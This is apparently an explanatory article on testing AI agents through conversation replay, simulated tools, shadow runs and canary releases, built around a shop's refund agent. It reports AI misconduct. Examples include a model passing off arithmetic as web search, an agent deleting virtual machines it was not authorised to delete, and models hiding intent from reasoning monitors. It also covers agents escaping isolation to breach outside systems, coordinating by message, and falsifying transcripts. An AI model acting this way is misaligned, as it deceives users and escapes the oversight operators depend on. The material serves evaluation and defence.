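Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, which used its browser tool to do arithmetic while presenting this to the user as a web search. When the researchers later replayed the GPT-5.1 release, their automated audit found the behaviour, so OpenAI would have found it before the release if it had been using the method then. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misalignment they know of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. As Williams and colleagues also note, one rediscovery of a fairly common behaviour is limited evidence that the audit would find others.

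The same habit produced the worst forecast for GPT-5.4, which was 21 times too low. To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations ($5.4 \to 5.4$), where they already knew the true rates. The model and the mix of conversations were the same, so any difference must have come from the replay environment. They also compared $5.4 \to 5.2$ with $5.4 \to 5.4$ to measure the effect of the change in conversations. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the biggest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the one that serves ChatGPT, which they have since fixed.

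The shop could use the same check before it trusts a replay of the new refund agent, by first replaying the current agent on complaints it has already handled in shadow. If the current agent made 27 errors in shadow and makes 5 in the replay, something in the replay is making the job easier. Perhaps the saved order records include notes that staff added after settling the complaint.

OpenAI now reports the check for new releases. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a replay of GPT-5.5 on its own ChatGPT conversations had a median error factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. These figures measure how faithful the replay is, not how well it forecasts a new model. OpenAI had also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but later changes to the replay software prevented a fair comparison with the real rates, so the release did not provide a second test of the forecasts.

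### Simulating an agent's tools

A chat reply depends mostly on the conversation, which OpenAI has on file. An agent's next step also depends on what its tools return, and a new agent may make calls that the old one never made. A coding run can contain hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and other systems, and nobody can reconstruct all of those systems as they were. Connecting the new agent to the live systems could cause the damage that the replay is supposed to predict. If the shop replayed last month's complaints with a live payment tool, it would pay last month's refunds again.

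OpenAI's solution is a tool simulator, a second language model that produces the response a tool would probably have given. Williams and colleagues gave it four aids:

- The record of the original run. If the new agent makes the same call as the old one, it can get the same result. The record also preserves outages and other tool failures, which often lead agents to misbehave.
- The code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container. The simulator can run commands there for real if they need no network.
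- A searchable database of calls and responses from other runs, which shows what each tool's output usually looks like.
- Read-only access to network services.

In a test of realism, a judge based on GPT-5.4 was shown the shared beginning of a run and two continuations in random order, one real and one using simulated tools. The judge had to pick the real one, so it would pick a perfect simulation half the time. It picked the simulated continuation in 11.6% of cases without the four aids and in 49.5% with all of them.

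This result depends on the judge. In July, OpenAI repeated the comparison for its newer model GPT-5.6 Sol, which also served as the judge, and the simulated run won 42% of the time. The agent and the judge had both changed, so it isn't clear whether the simulation had become worse or the judge better. A realistic response can also be wrong. For example, a simulated payment service might accept a second refund for the same kettle when the real service would refuse it. The refund agent has only a few tools, so the shop could imitate them without a language model, using saved order records and a short program that applies the payment provider's known rules.

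A better test is whether agents misbehave as often in the replay as they did in reality. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding work, it misbehaved at close to the real rates. They then used about 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees with Codex, the company's coding agent, to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave in the same job. They predicted more misaligned behaviour from GPT-5.5 than from GPT-5.4 in most categories.

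OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the predicted increase as slight and almost entirely low in severity. GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on what code it could change, and acted when the user had only asked a question. The monitor grades severity from 0 to 4, and level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. The rate at level 3 was 0.01% for both models.

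For GPT-5.6 Sol, the replay predicted more level 3 actions than for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a rise of similar size when it monitored the model's use inside the company. In one real case, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The agent could not find them, so it chose three others without asking, and unsaved work may have been lost. The agreement between replay and monitoring is the best evidence so far that replay can forecast how agents behave. But some of the replayed runs came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast did not rely only on the old model's work.

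### Why real traffic is harder to recognise as a test

A test is less useful if the model recognises it and behaves better than usual. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

Replayed messages come from real users, so they lack the usual signs of a test. Williams and colleagues asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 whether full transcripts came from real use or a test. The copies labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% for conventional test sets. The conventional tests were recognisable mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named "solution.py". In many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests, people were trying out the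 model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The researchers also searched the model's reasoning for explicit remarks that it was being tested. These appeared in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of replayed ones and 26.8% of runs in a set of tests for scheming.

All of these figures are for a chat model replayed on its own conversations. An agent could also notice oddities in its tools, such as a payment service that always replies in exactly the same words. But it would find it harder than the judge of realism did to tell a simulation from a real run, because it would not have the real run for comparison.

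### What a replay can miss

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages. A replay of a million conversations would probably miss a disaster that happens once in ten million. OpenAI therefore still relies on tests that deliberately provoke rare failures.

The method also generates only one response per conversation, so it can't show how a user would react or what the model would do next. In early experiments, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. Further turns may matter more for a refund agent. It could offer a replacement that half the customers would refuse, and the old records wouldn't show this because those customers never received the offer.

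People may also give a more capable model harder work, and a new tool or a holiday season can change the mix of requests. The rates often varied more from week to week under the same model than from one release to the next, although OpenAI was also changing its system prompts during that time. Williams and colleagues sampled from long periods and now think the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts. For the shop, a replay of November's complaints may be a poor guide to January, when people return their Christmas presents. The shop would need a shadow run on January's complaints to see how the agent handles them.

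Graders are another weak point because many forms of deception are visible only in the model's reasoning, and graders may miss them if the model leaves out its intentions. This is a practical problem with OpenAI's latest flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, but also that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. Some of the improvement could therefore come from graders missing misbehaviour, although OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests that told it to try. In a later note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

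### Checking the method from outside

None of these results comes from an independent test. OpenAI invented the method, owns the conversations and used its own models as graders. It did publish results that make the replay look worse, including the method's failure to beat the assumption of no change. Williams and colleagues also corrected a copying error in the earlier rate of fabricated facts. That error had made the replay look better than it was. But an outside group can't repeat the main comparison, because the conversations are private.

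Outsiders can replay public conversations instead. WildChat contains about a million conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with each of three newer models and compared the resulting rates with the real ones. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, against 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat replays also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning. When the graders couldn't either, the mean error factor for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

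*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to 15 models from four companies. Its ranking closely matched one from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool, on the 11 models both covered. However, an OpenAI model did the judging, and Sheahan and Carroll had no private data from the other companies to check the actual rates.

For agents, WildChat is a poor substitute for companies' private data. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely tied to agent work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations in their sample have at most two user messages, and few resemble long tasks that use tools. They call for public datasets of such tasks that companies have checked against their private data.

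## What shadow results leave unknown

Suppose the repaired refund agent now handles its 2,000 complaints in shadow without proposing a single unsafe payment. The result is encouraging, but the agent could still have a surprisingly high failure rate. The test conditions also end as soon as the agent is allowed to act.

### How much a clean run proves

Assume that each case fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ cases all succeed is then $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

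$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the clean run alone can't establish that.

For Wu's output monitor, which had 26 clean days in shadow, the rule gives 3/26, or 11.5%, and the exact equation gives 10.9%. A monitor that raised a false alarm on one day in nine, or about 40 days a year, would still have had roughly a 5% chance of such a window. Lower bounds need much longer runs:

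| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Time at 100 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300 days |

If the refund agent abstains on 300 of its 2,000 complaints, only the other 1,700 count, and the bound is 0.18%. At 85 decisions a day, that still allows about 55 unsafe payments a year. Whether that is acceptable to the shop depends on the size of the payments. If the harness refuses any payment above $200, the shop can work out without a longer trial that it would lose at most $11,000 a year.

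An unfit agent can also pass by luck. One that fails in 1 case in 1,000 has about a 14% chance of completing 2,000 decisions without a failure. If the shop responds to each failed trial with a change that fixes nothing and then starts a new trial, the agent has about an even chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The shop should therefore count the failed trials and report that number alongside the successful trial.

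The rule also assumes independence, which complaints often lack. A bad batch of kettles might bring in hundreds of nearly identical messages, and an agent that handles one correctly will probably handle the rest correctly too. If 3,000 complaints fall into 300 groups of ten, and the agent always treats the ten alike, the shop has in effect tested 300 cases. The bound is then 1% instead of 0.1%. For groups of $m$ cases whose outcomes have correlation $\rho$, the effective number of cases is

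$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the 3,000 complaints provide about as much evidence as 545 independent ones. A clean run has no failures to estimate the correlation from, so the shop has to guess it, perhaps from mistakes that earlier versions repeated on similar complaints.

Each change to the agent restarts the count, and changes outside the model can greatly affect how the agent behaves. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during such work. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this tendency could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt. A shop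 that replaces its own harness can't assume that the change will also help.

Replaying past complaints through the new version can preserve some of the evidence from the old one, because the new version can fail only where the old one failed or where the two differ. If both versions make the same proposals on 2,000 replayed complaints, the rate of differences is at most 0.15%, with 95% confidence. If the old version also made 2,000 decisions without a failure, the same bound applies to its failure rate. The new version's failure rate is then at most 0.3%, with 90% confidence.

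The shop can lower a bound faster by collecting cases in which a particular failure is possible than by waiting for ordinary complaints. Suppose 2% of complaints concern an item that the shop has already refunded. If the agent handles 300 varied examples correctly, it fails on at most 1% of such complaints, or 0.02% of all complaints. Ordinary traffic would need about 15,000 complaints handled without this failure to give the same bound. This method works only for failures that somebody has thought of.

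### Consequences the agent never meets

During a shadow run, staff settle every complaint, so the agent starts each job from records they have kept in order. It never has to recover a payment it sent to the wrong account or answer a customer confused by its own email.

Shadow results leave more unknown as tasks get longer. Suppose that at each step the agent has a 1% chance of departing from the recorded path, meaning the actions that people actually took. The chance of at least one departure in $T$ steps is $1-0.99^T$, which is 5% over 5 steps, 39% over 50 and 95% over 300. After even a harmless departure, such as checking the stock before the order instead of after it, the records can't show what the agent would have seen from then on.

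Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how costly such departures can be in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Imitation learning trains a system to copy an expert. Suppose the learner picks a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations the expert gets into, and each wrong step costs at most 1. If the learner recovered from every mistake at once, it would lose about $\varepsilon T$ over the task. But a mistake can take it into a situation that the expert never got into and therefore never demonstrated. In the worst case, it then goes wrong at every remaining step. A mistake at the first step costs $T$, one at the second costs $T-1$, and so on, so the expected loss is at most

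$$\varepsilon\,(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \le \varepsilon T^2.$$

With a 1% error rate over 50 steps, a learner averages 0.5 wrong steps if it always recovers from an error and about 11 if it never does.

The worst case is pessimistic for an agent that can notice and correct its mistakes. But like $\varepsilon$, the disagreement rate from a shadow run describes the agent's choices in situations that staff created, so a low rate doesn't measure how well the agent recovers from problems it caused itself.

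Researchers on self-driving cars met this problem earlier. In an open-loop test, the system predicts the steering for recorded images, and its predictions don't affect the car's path. In a closed-loop test, the system steers, usually in a simulator, and has to deal with the results. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla et al., 2018) compared the two and found that systems with the same prediction error on recorded data could drive very differently. For example, suppose one system alternates between steering slightly too far left and slightly too far right, while another always steers slightly too far left. Their average errors are the same size, but only the second ends up off the road. The paper also found that a better choice of data and error measure made the recorded tests considerably more informative. Shadow deployment is an open-loop test, and the shop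 can improve it in the same way.

The evidence for language-model agents is less direct. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases in which the company's models gained access to outside systems during security tests. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 kept maintaining that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later showed the tool responses from that run, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system than the model had been during the run. A test that presents steps in isolation can therefore overstate how well a model will judge the same steps after hours of its own work. But this was one run on an unusual task, and it doesn't measure how fast errors grow.

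OpenAI describes a similar reversal in the Hugging Face case. One agent paused after recognising that running code on the outside company's system was unauthorised. Another agent then gave it permission and a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. A test that ended at the pause would have graded that agent as safe. Simulating further turns did little to improve OpenAI's chat forecasts, but agents that work for hours and exchange messages have more opportunities to change course.

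Many operators avoid the problem by keeping tasks short. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) cites Pan and colleagues' 2025 survey of 306 practitioners, in which 68% of production agents ran for at most 10 steps before they needed a person. If each step had a 1% chance of departing from the record, about one in ten 10-step runs would do so.

Longer tasks need tests in which the agent has to deal with its own mistakes. Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed in 2011 that the learner should act while the expert labels the right action in each situation the learner reaches. If the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes with little added loss, the total loss then grows in proportion to $T$ rather than $T^2$. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991) describes a simpler method that Dean Pomerleau used for a self-driving van. He shifted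 the camera images so that the van appeared to be off-centre and trained the network to steer back. Similarly, the shop can use copies of its systems to give the agent an order record in which the agent's own refund went to the wrong customer, then check whether the agent notices, stops and reports it.

### Staff as an imperfect standard

Suppose staff get 5% of refund decisions wrong. A perfect agent would disagree with them on 5% of complaints, and an agent that reproduced all their mistakes would never disagree. Now take an agent that errs on 2% of complaints, independently of staff, where the only choices are to pay or refuse. The two disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

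$$0.02 \times 0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.98 = 0.068.$$

A shop that required less than 5% disagreement with its staff would reject this agent, which disagreed 6.8% of the time, and accept the one that copies staff mistakes. The risk of accepting an agent that copies mistakes is greater if the shop has tuned it on past staff decisions.

When the policy allows more than one answer, employees also disagree with each other. If staff choose a refund 60% of the time and a replacement 40% of the time, two employees who choose independently will differ on 48% of such complaints without either being wrong. The shop can measure how often its own employees disagree by having two of them separately handle the same few hundred complaints. If they differ on 7%, it makes little sense to require the agent to differ from either of them on less than 5%.

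Blind grading helps, but graders still make mistakes. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Automated graders can also be misled. When Anthropic later ran new monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, they missed it because the model's reasoning led them to treat its surroundings as simulated. The shop's graders should therefore judge the proposed refund against the order and the policy before they read the agent's explanation.

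Some complaints can be checked without relying on anyone's judgement. If the customer sends the kettle back, the warehouse can check whether it is cracked. By inspecting a sample of returned items, the shop can estimate how often the agent and the staff are each wrong. It has to choose the sample at random, because the items that customers return of their own accord may not be typical.

No grading scheme can correct for people who behave differently once the agent acts. Customers may discover that a photograph of a crack gets a refund within a minute, and some will make false claims using photographs of other people's kettles. Employees who no longer settle complaints may stop writing the notes about phone calls that the agent relied on during shadow deployment. A warehouse worker who used to query odd refunds may assume that the agent has already checked them. Juan Perdomo and colleagues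 named this kind of feedback in *Performative Prediction* (2020), which studies predictions that change the outcomes they are meant to predict.

A shadow run can't show how customers would react to the agent's proposals, because customers never see them. Employees can expose some of the agent's weaknesses beforehand by posing as dishonest customers. To learn about the rest, the shop has to let the agent act on a few real complaints.

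### When a test reaches real systems

A trial is harmless only if no write reaches a real system. In 2026, agents in tests at OpenAI and Anthropic acted on real systems while their operators believed they couldn't. Both companies were testing how well their models could attack computer systems and had reduced the usual safeguards for that purpose. These tests were not shadow deployments, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

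Agents at OpenAI got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised part of the company's research infrastructure and, from 11 July, Hugging Face's systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

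OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. A security alert led OpenAI to the activity on 19 July. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning but wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

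Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, disclosed that the company's models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models' prompts stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open, so they had no barrier to get around. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure. It searched about 141,000 transcripts and found these incidents but missed one from January. It found that one in August, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, all in tests built by one outside partner. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, points out that the earliest incident known at the time had gone undetected for about three months.

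The shop is much more likely to make a configuration mistake like Anthropic's than to face an attack like the one at OpenAI. For example, someone might copy the live harness's settings into the shadow harness, which would then start issuing the refunds the agent proposes.

METR's investigation also found that agents had successfully falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although always on a small scale. The agents had wrongly assumed that an automatic scorer would check how they reached their answers. The shop judges its shadow agent almost entirely from stored proposals, so the harness should save them where the agent's tools can't reach them.

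Both companies announced changes in August:

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Bars internet access by default in security tests and requires a check of the setup before each one | Adds controls so that one compromised service doesn't open the way to the internet or other internal networks |
| Environment | Moved its high-risk internal security tests to stronger isolation | Is introducing more isolated environments for code that models write |
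| Tests of the isolation | Asks partners to have the model try to escape first, under close supervision | Is investing in continuous automated attacks on its own isolation |
| Monitoring | Blocks suspected escape attempts, ends the run and alerts a person | Monitors reasoning in all training by trial and error and all tests that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Response | Requires partners' monitors to end any run that leaves its stated scope | Expects staff to pause activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false |

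Another of Anthropic's rules is that testers should phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, because a claim can turn out to be false. The shop therefore shouldn't tell its agent that all payments are simulated. If the interception failed, that claim would give the agent a reason to ignore evidence that the payments were real.

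Testers should also confirm that each task has a solution, because agents with an impossible task often look for another way to finish it. OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks in its test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. A shadow harness that answers every payment request with an error could create similar pressure on a smaller scale. The harness could instead reply "request received", which is true and gives the agent less reason to try another route.

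Anthropic has since given its models routine tasks in environments with deliberately weakened isolation and something useful just outside, as *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. According to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026), the latest models misused what they found in 0.6% to 1.6% of cases, compared with 12.7% and 25.8% for two earlier ones. Describing the environment and adding six rules to the prompt reduced attempts to leave by 68% to 96%.

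Anthropic cautions that these rates don't estimate how often models would do this in real use. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also showed signs of suspecting a test in 67% of the scenarios, and the company can't tell whether that suspicion made its models more careful. Still, models made some attempts even in the best result for written rules, so the shop needs read-only credentials as well as a clear prompt. Before the first live complaint, and again after every change to the harness, it should send a dummy payment request through the shadow system and check the payment provider's records to confirm nothing arrived.

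## Gradual release and automatic return to the previous version

Customers never see what a shadow agent proposes, so the shop eventually has to let a new version act. The new version starts with a small share of the work. This is called a canary release, after the birds that miners used to detect gas.

Suppose the refund agent has been paying refunds under $200 on its own for some months and gets 2% of them wrong. The shop has written a new prompt, which has passed its offline tests and its shadow run. When an agent acts alone for the first time, the previous version is the shop's staff, and the shop can hand the work back to them only if it has kept enough of them.

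### Two phases before a version becomes permanent

The release is a loop:

1. The shop freezes both versions, so that neither changes during the comparison.
2. It routes 10% of eligible complaints, chosen at random, to the new version. Each customer stays with one version.
3. It compares the outcomes of the two versions over the same days.
4. It stops the release or raises the share to 50% and then 100%, according to a rule it wrote down beforehand.
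5. If it stops, it restores the old version for all complaints.

Random routing keeps the new version from getting only the simple complaints, which would make it look better than it is. Comparing both versions over the same days keeps seasonal changes from affecting the result.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* builds a similar loop for agents that rewrite their own prompts, tools or memory. Its "two-phase commitment" separates passing a test from becoming permanent. A frozen candidate must pass an offline audit on fresh cases, along with fixed checks such as its tool permissions, before it can act. It then runs as a canary, and the operators commit to it only if it also meets the canary criteria. If it fails, it loses its access and the operators restore the old version.

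Besides limiting a canary's share of traffic, the operators can restrict which customers it serves, which tools it may use, how many tool calls it makes and how long it runs. The paper also calls for an explicit stop condition and a person or program with the authority to apply it. The candidate stays frozen throughout the canary, so it must not modify itself while it acts.

An agent that keeps proposing changes will eventually get a bad one past any fixed test by luck. The paper therefore gives each new candidate a smaller share of one error budget. With a total budget $\alpha$, candidate number $j$ gets

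$$\frac{6\alpha}{\pi^2 j^2}.$$

If $\alpha$ is 5%, the chance of passing wrongly is at most 3% for the first candidate, 0.8% for the second and 0.03% for the tenth, and these limits never add up to more than 5%. The count doesn't restart after a rejection or a rollback, so each new candidate needs more evidence to pass than the one before.

Small losses can also add up. If each version is allowed to be one percentage point worse than its predecessor, ten updates can lower performance by ten points without any of them failing the comparison. The paper instead compares protected abilities with a fixed reference version, and requires a separate test before anyone replaces that reference.

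The audit also has to allow for a grader that favours the new version. In a simulation with no real agent, harmful candidates lowered the true score by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the grader's bias added 0.25, so they appeared to be improvements. A gate that used the grader's scores uncorrected accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated campaigns. A second gate, which estimated the bias on a separate sample and subtracted it, accepted no harmful candidates, but with 5,000 cases in each sample it also rejected about a third of the good ones. The shop would need 100 days to collect those 10,000 cases for one candidate and one measure.

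### What has to go back together

The shop needs to save everything that determines the agent's behaviour together as one numbered version, because restoring last week's prompt is not enough if other parts of the agent have changed since.

| Component | What can go wrong if the shop restores only the rest |
|---|---|
| Model | The provider's general model name now leads to a newer model, which nobody tested with the old prompt |
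| Prompt and settings | The old model follows instructions written for the new one |
| Tools | The old agent sends "4000", meaning cents, to a payment tool that now expects dollars |
| Permissions | The old agent keeps the new one's right to pay up to $500 |
| Retrieval data | The old agent looks up policy documents rewritten for the new one |
| Memory format | The old agent misreads notes that the new one saved |
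| Routing | Some complaints still go to the new version |

Some data should stay current after a rollback. If the shop extended its returns deadline during the canary, the old agent needs the new deadline. The shop should therefore store facts about the business apart from the material it wrote to steer the agent. If the new version has filled memory with errors, the shop has to correct them separately.

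Some tasks will also be halfway through when a rollback begins. During a normal upgrade, the simplest rule is to let each task finish on the version that started it. This is dangerous when the shop is withdrawing a faulty version, because that version would keep making payments. The harness should stop each of the faulty version's tasks before the next tool call that changes something, and cancel any payments waiting for approval. After checking which changes have already gone through, the old version can start again from the original complaint, since the faulty version's reasoning might mislead it. If the faulty version paid for the kettle but crashed before updating the record, a fresh start could pay for it twice, so such complaints are best left to staff.

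Operators should practise rolling back before they need to. In the robot simulations of Qin and colleagues, rollback failed to restore safe operation in about one attempt in five. *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment*, a guide from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, recommends triggering a rollback deliberately while testing the release process. It also recommends alarms that restore the previous version automatically, within minutes, when quality crosses a threshold. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* suggests repeating the rollback test every quarter. This is a vendor's advice without measurements, but a drill takes little effort and can reveal problems such as a missing file, which are much easier to fix before an incident.

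### How long it takes to notice a worse version

Automatic rollback is only as fast as the evidence that triggers it. Suppose the new prompt raises the refund agent's failure rate from 2% to 4%. The shop wants an 80% chance of detecting this (the test's power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally good. With equal groups, each version must handle about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[0.02 \times 0.98 + 0.04 \times 0.96]}{(0.04-0.02)^2} \approx 1{,}140$$

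complaints. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% power. By then the new version has produced about 46 failures, twice as many as the old one would have.

The size of the change makes an enormous difference:

| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Cases for each version | Failures by the new version | Days at 50 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
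| 2% | 20% | 44 | 9 | 1 |
| 2% | 10% | 134 | 13 | 3 |
| 2% | 4% | 1,140 | 46 | 23 |
| 2% | 3% | 3,820 | 115 | 76 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 | 47 | 470 |

A canary release quickly reveals a disastrous version but may never reveal a slightly worse one. When the new version handles 10% of complaints, about 800 of its cases are enough to detect a rise from 2% to 4%, because the much larger group on the old version gives a more precise rate for comparison. At 10 complaints a day, collecting those cases takes 80 days.

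Few managers would wait 80 days before checking the results, but each check is another opportunity for random variation to cause a false alarm. If the shop applies the ordinary 5% test at five evenly spaced times and stops at the first alarm, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%. With 20 checks it is about 25%, and with unlimited checks a false alarm is eventually certain. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* therefore requires either statistics designed for repeated monitoring or fixed operational limits.

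Medical trials often use group-sequential designs, which divide the 5% risk of a false positive among a few planned checks. One common plan with five checks stops the trial at the first check only if the evidence is overwhelming, and requires slightly stronger evidence at the last check than an ordinary test would. A trial that runs to the end under this plan needs about 3% more cases than one with a single test.

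A test that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s allows a check after every case. If the shop knows from long experience that the old version fails in 2% of cases, it can keep a running score of how much better a 4% rate explains the new version's results than a 2% rate does:

- The score starts at 1.
- Each failure multiplies it by 0.04/0.02, which is 2.
- Each success multiplies it by 0.96/0.98, which is about 0.98.
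- At 16 or more, the shop stops the release.
- At 0.21 or less, it expands the release.

The same 5% and 80% as before give the two limits, $0.80/0.05 = 16$ and $0.20/0.95 \approx 0.21$. Five failures in the first 38 complaints would stop the release, and 76 successes in a row at the start would expand it. On average the test needs about 260 cases if the new version fails at 4% and about 220 if it fails at 2%. The expected number of failures before a decision falls from 46 to about 10. Part of this saving comes from treating the old rate as known and testing only whether the new version is worse. A single test with the same two assumptions would need about 390 cases.

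The test assumes that complaints are independent, which they wouldn't be if a bad batch of kettles caused many of them. It also assumes that the shop knows how each case ended. If customers take up to two weeks to report a mistake, the shop should wait two weeks after handling a complaint before counting it as a success.

Some failures should stop the canary before there is enough data for a statistical comparison. The harness can stop it at the first payment to the wrong person, or when the day's refunds exceed a fixed sum. The shop will sometimes stop a good version this way, but a day on the old version does little harm.

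### Why delay matters more for a fast agent

The harm from a faulty version is roughly

$$\text{actions per day} \times \text{failure rate} \times \text{cost per failure} \times (\text{detection delay} + \text{rollback delay}).$$

Reducing the canary's share reduces the first factor but lengthens the detection delay, since evidence arrives more slowly. If a test needs 260 cases, a 4% failure rate produces about 10 failures whether those cases take three days or a month. A small share saves money during the delays that don't depend on traffic, such as the two weeks before customers report mistakes. For a canary with $\lambda$ cases a day, a failure rate $p$, a test that needs $n$ cases and a fixed delay of $d$ days, the expected number of failures is about

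$$p\,(n+\lambda d).$$

With a 14-day delay, a canary handling 10 complaints a day makes about 16 mistakes over 40 days before the shop stops it, and one handling 100 a day makes about 66 over about 17 days. The shop can do better than either by shortening the delay, for example by having staff grade a random sample of refunds every evening.

### Gandalf and the faults it can see

*Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that monitors software releases in Microsoft's Azure cloud and stops the bad ones. On most days in the period the paper plots, more than 300 releases were under way, so a crash could have many possible causes. The system first looks for faults that are unusually frequent compared with the past 30 days, then works out which release to blame. A fault on a machine counts as a vote for blaming software installed there shortly before, and as a veto against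 blaming software installed only afterwards. Finally, the system decides whether the release may continue, based on how many machines and customers the problem affects.

A fast layer examines the hour before and after each installation and decides in about five minutes. A slower layer covers 30 days and takes about three hours. It is needed to catch delayed faults, such as a network update that crashed machines 24 to 72 hours after installation.

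Over eight months in 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the software on the machines that host customers' work, with 92.4% precision. It blocked 99.2% of the suspicious releases before they reached general production, and no bad release caused a high-impact incident. For the services that manage those machines, Gandalf raised 39 alarms in more than 1,200 regional deployments. Two of the alarms were false, and it missed two real problems. Recall normally means the share of real problems caught, which on these counts is 37 of 39, or 95%. Li and colleagues report recall of 99.8%, which seems to be the share of approved deployments that were sound.

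Gandalf stops a release automatically but leaves the rollback to the release manager. People can also override the stop. In one case, a team was sure that certain failures were unrelated to its update, and the release manager bypassed the stop. Gandalf stopped the release again at the next stage, and the team then found that its update had caused the failures.

Gandalf's signals include crashes, restarts, failed requests, and memory and processor use. These would reveal a refund agent that crashes or sends malformed payment requests, but not one that misreads the returns policy and refunds $40 for a kettle two months past the deadline. In that case, the payment succeeds, the email goes out and the machines run normally. An agent that pays every claim might even produce fewer technical errors than one that checks the order carefully.

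The same method could still work if the shop tracked signals about the refunds themselves, such as the average refund, the share of claims refused, refunds on old orders and customers who write again within a week. A jump in refunds on old orders would reveal the misread policy within a day or so, but only if someone had thought to track them. Gandalf also depended on engineers' judgment. Its recall fell by 73.2% when Li and colleagues removed the importance weights that engineers had assigned to new kinds of fault.

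### A reversal that made the fault worse

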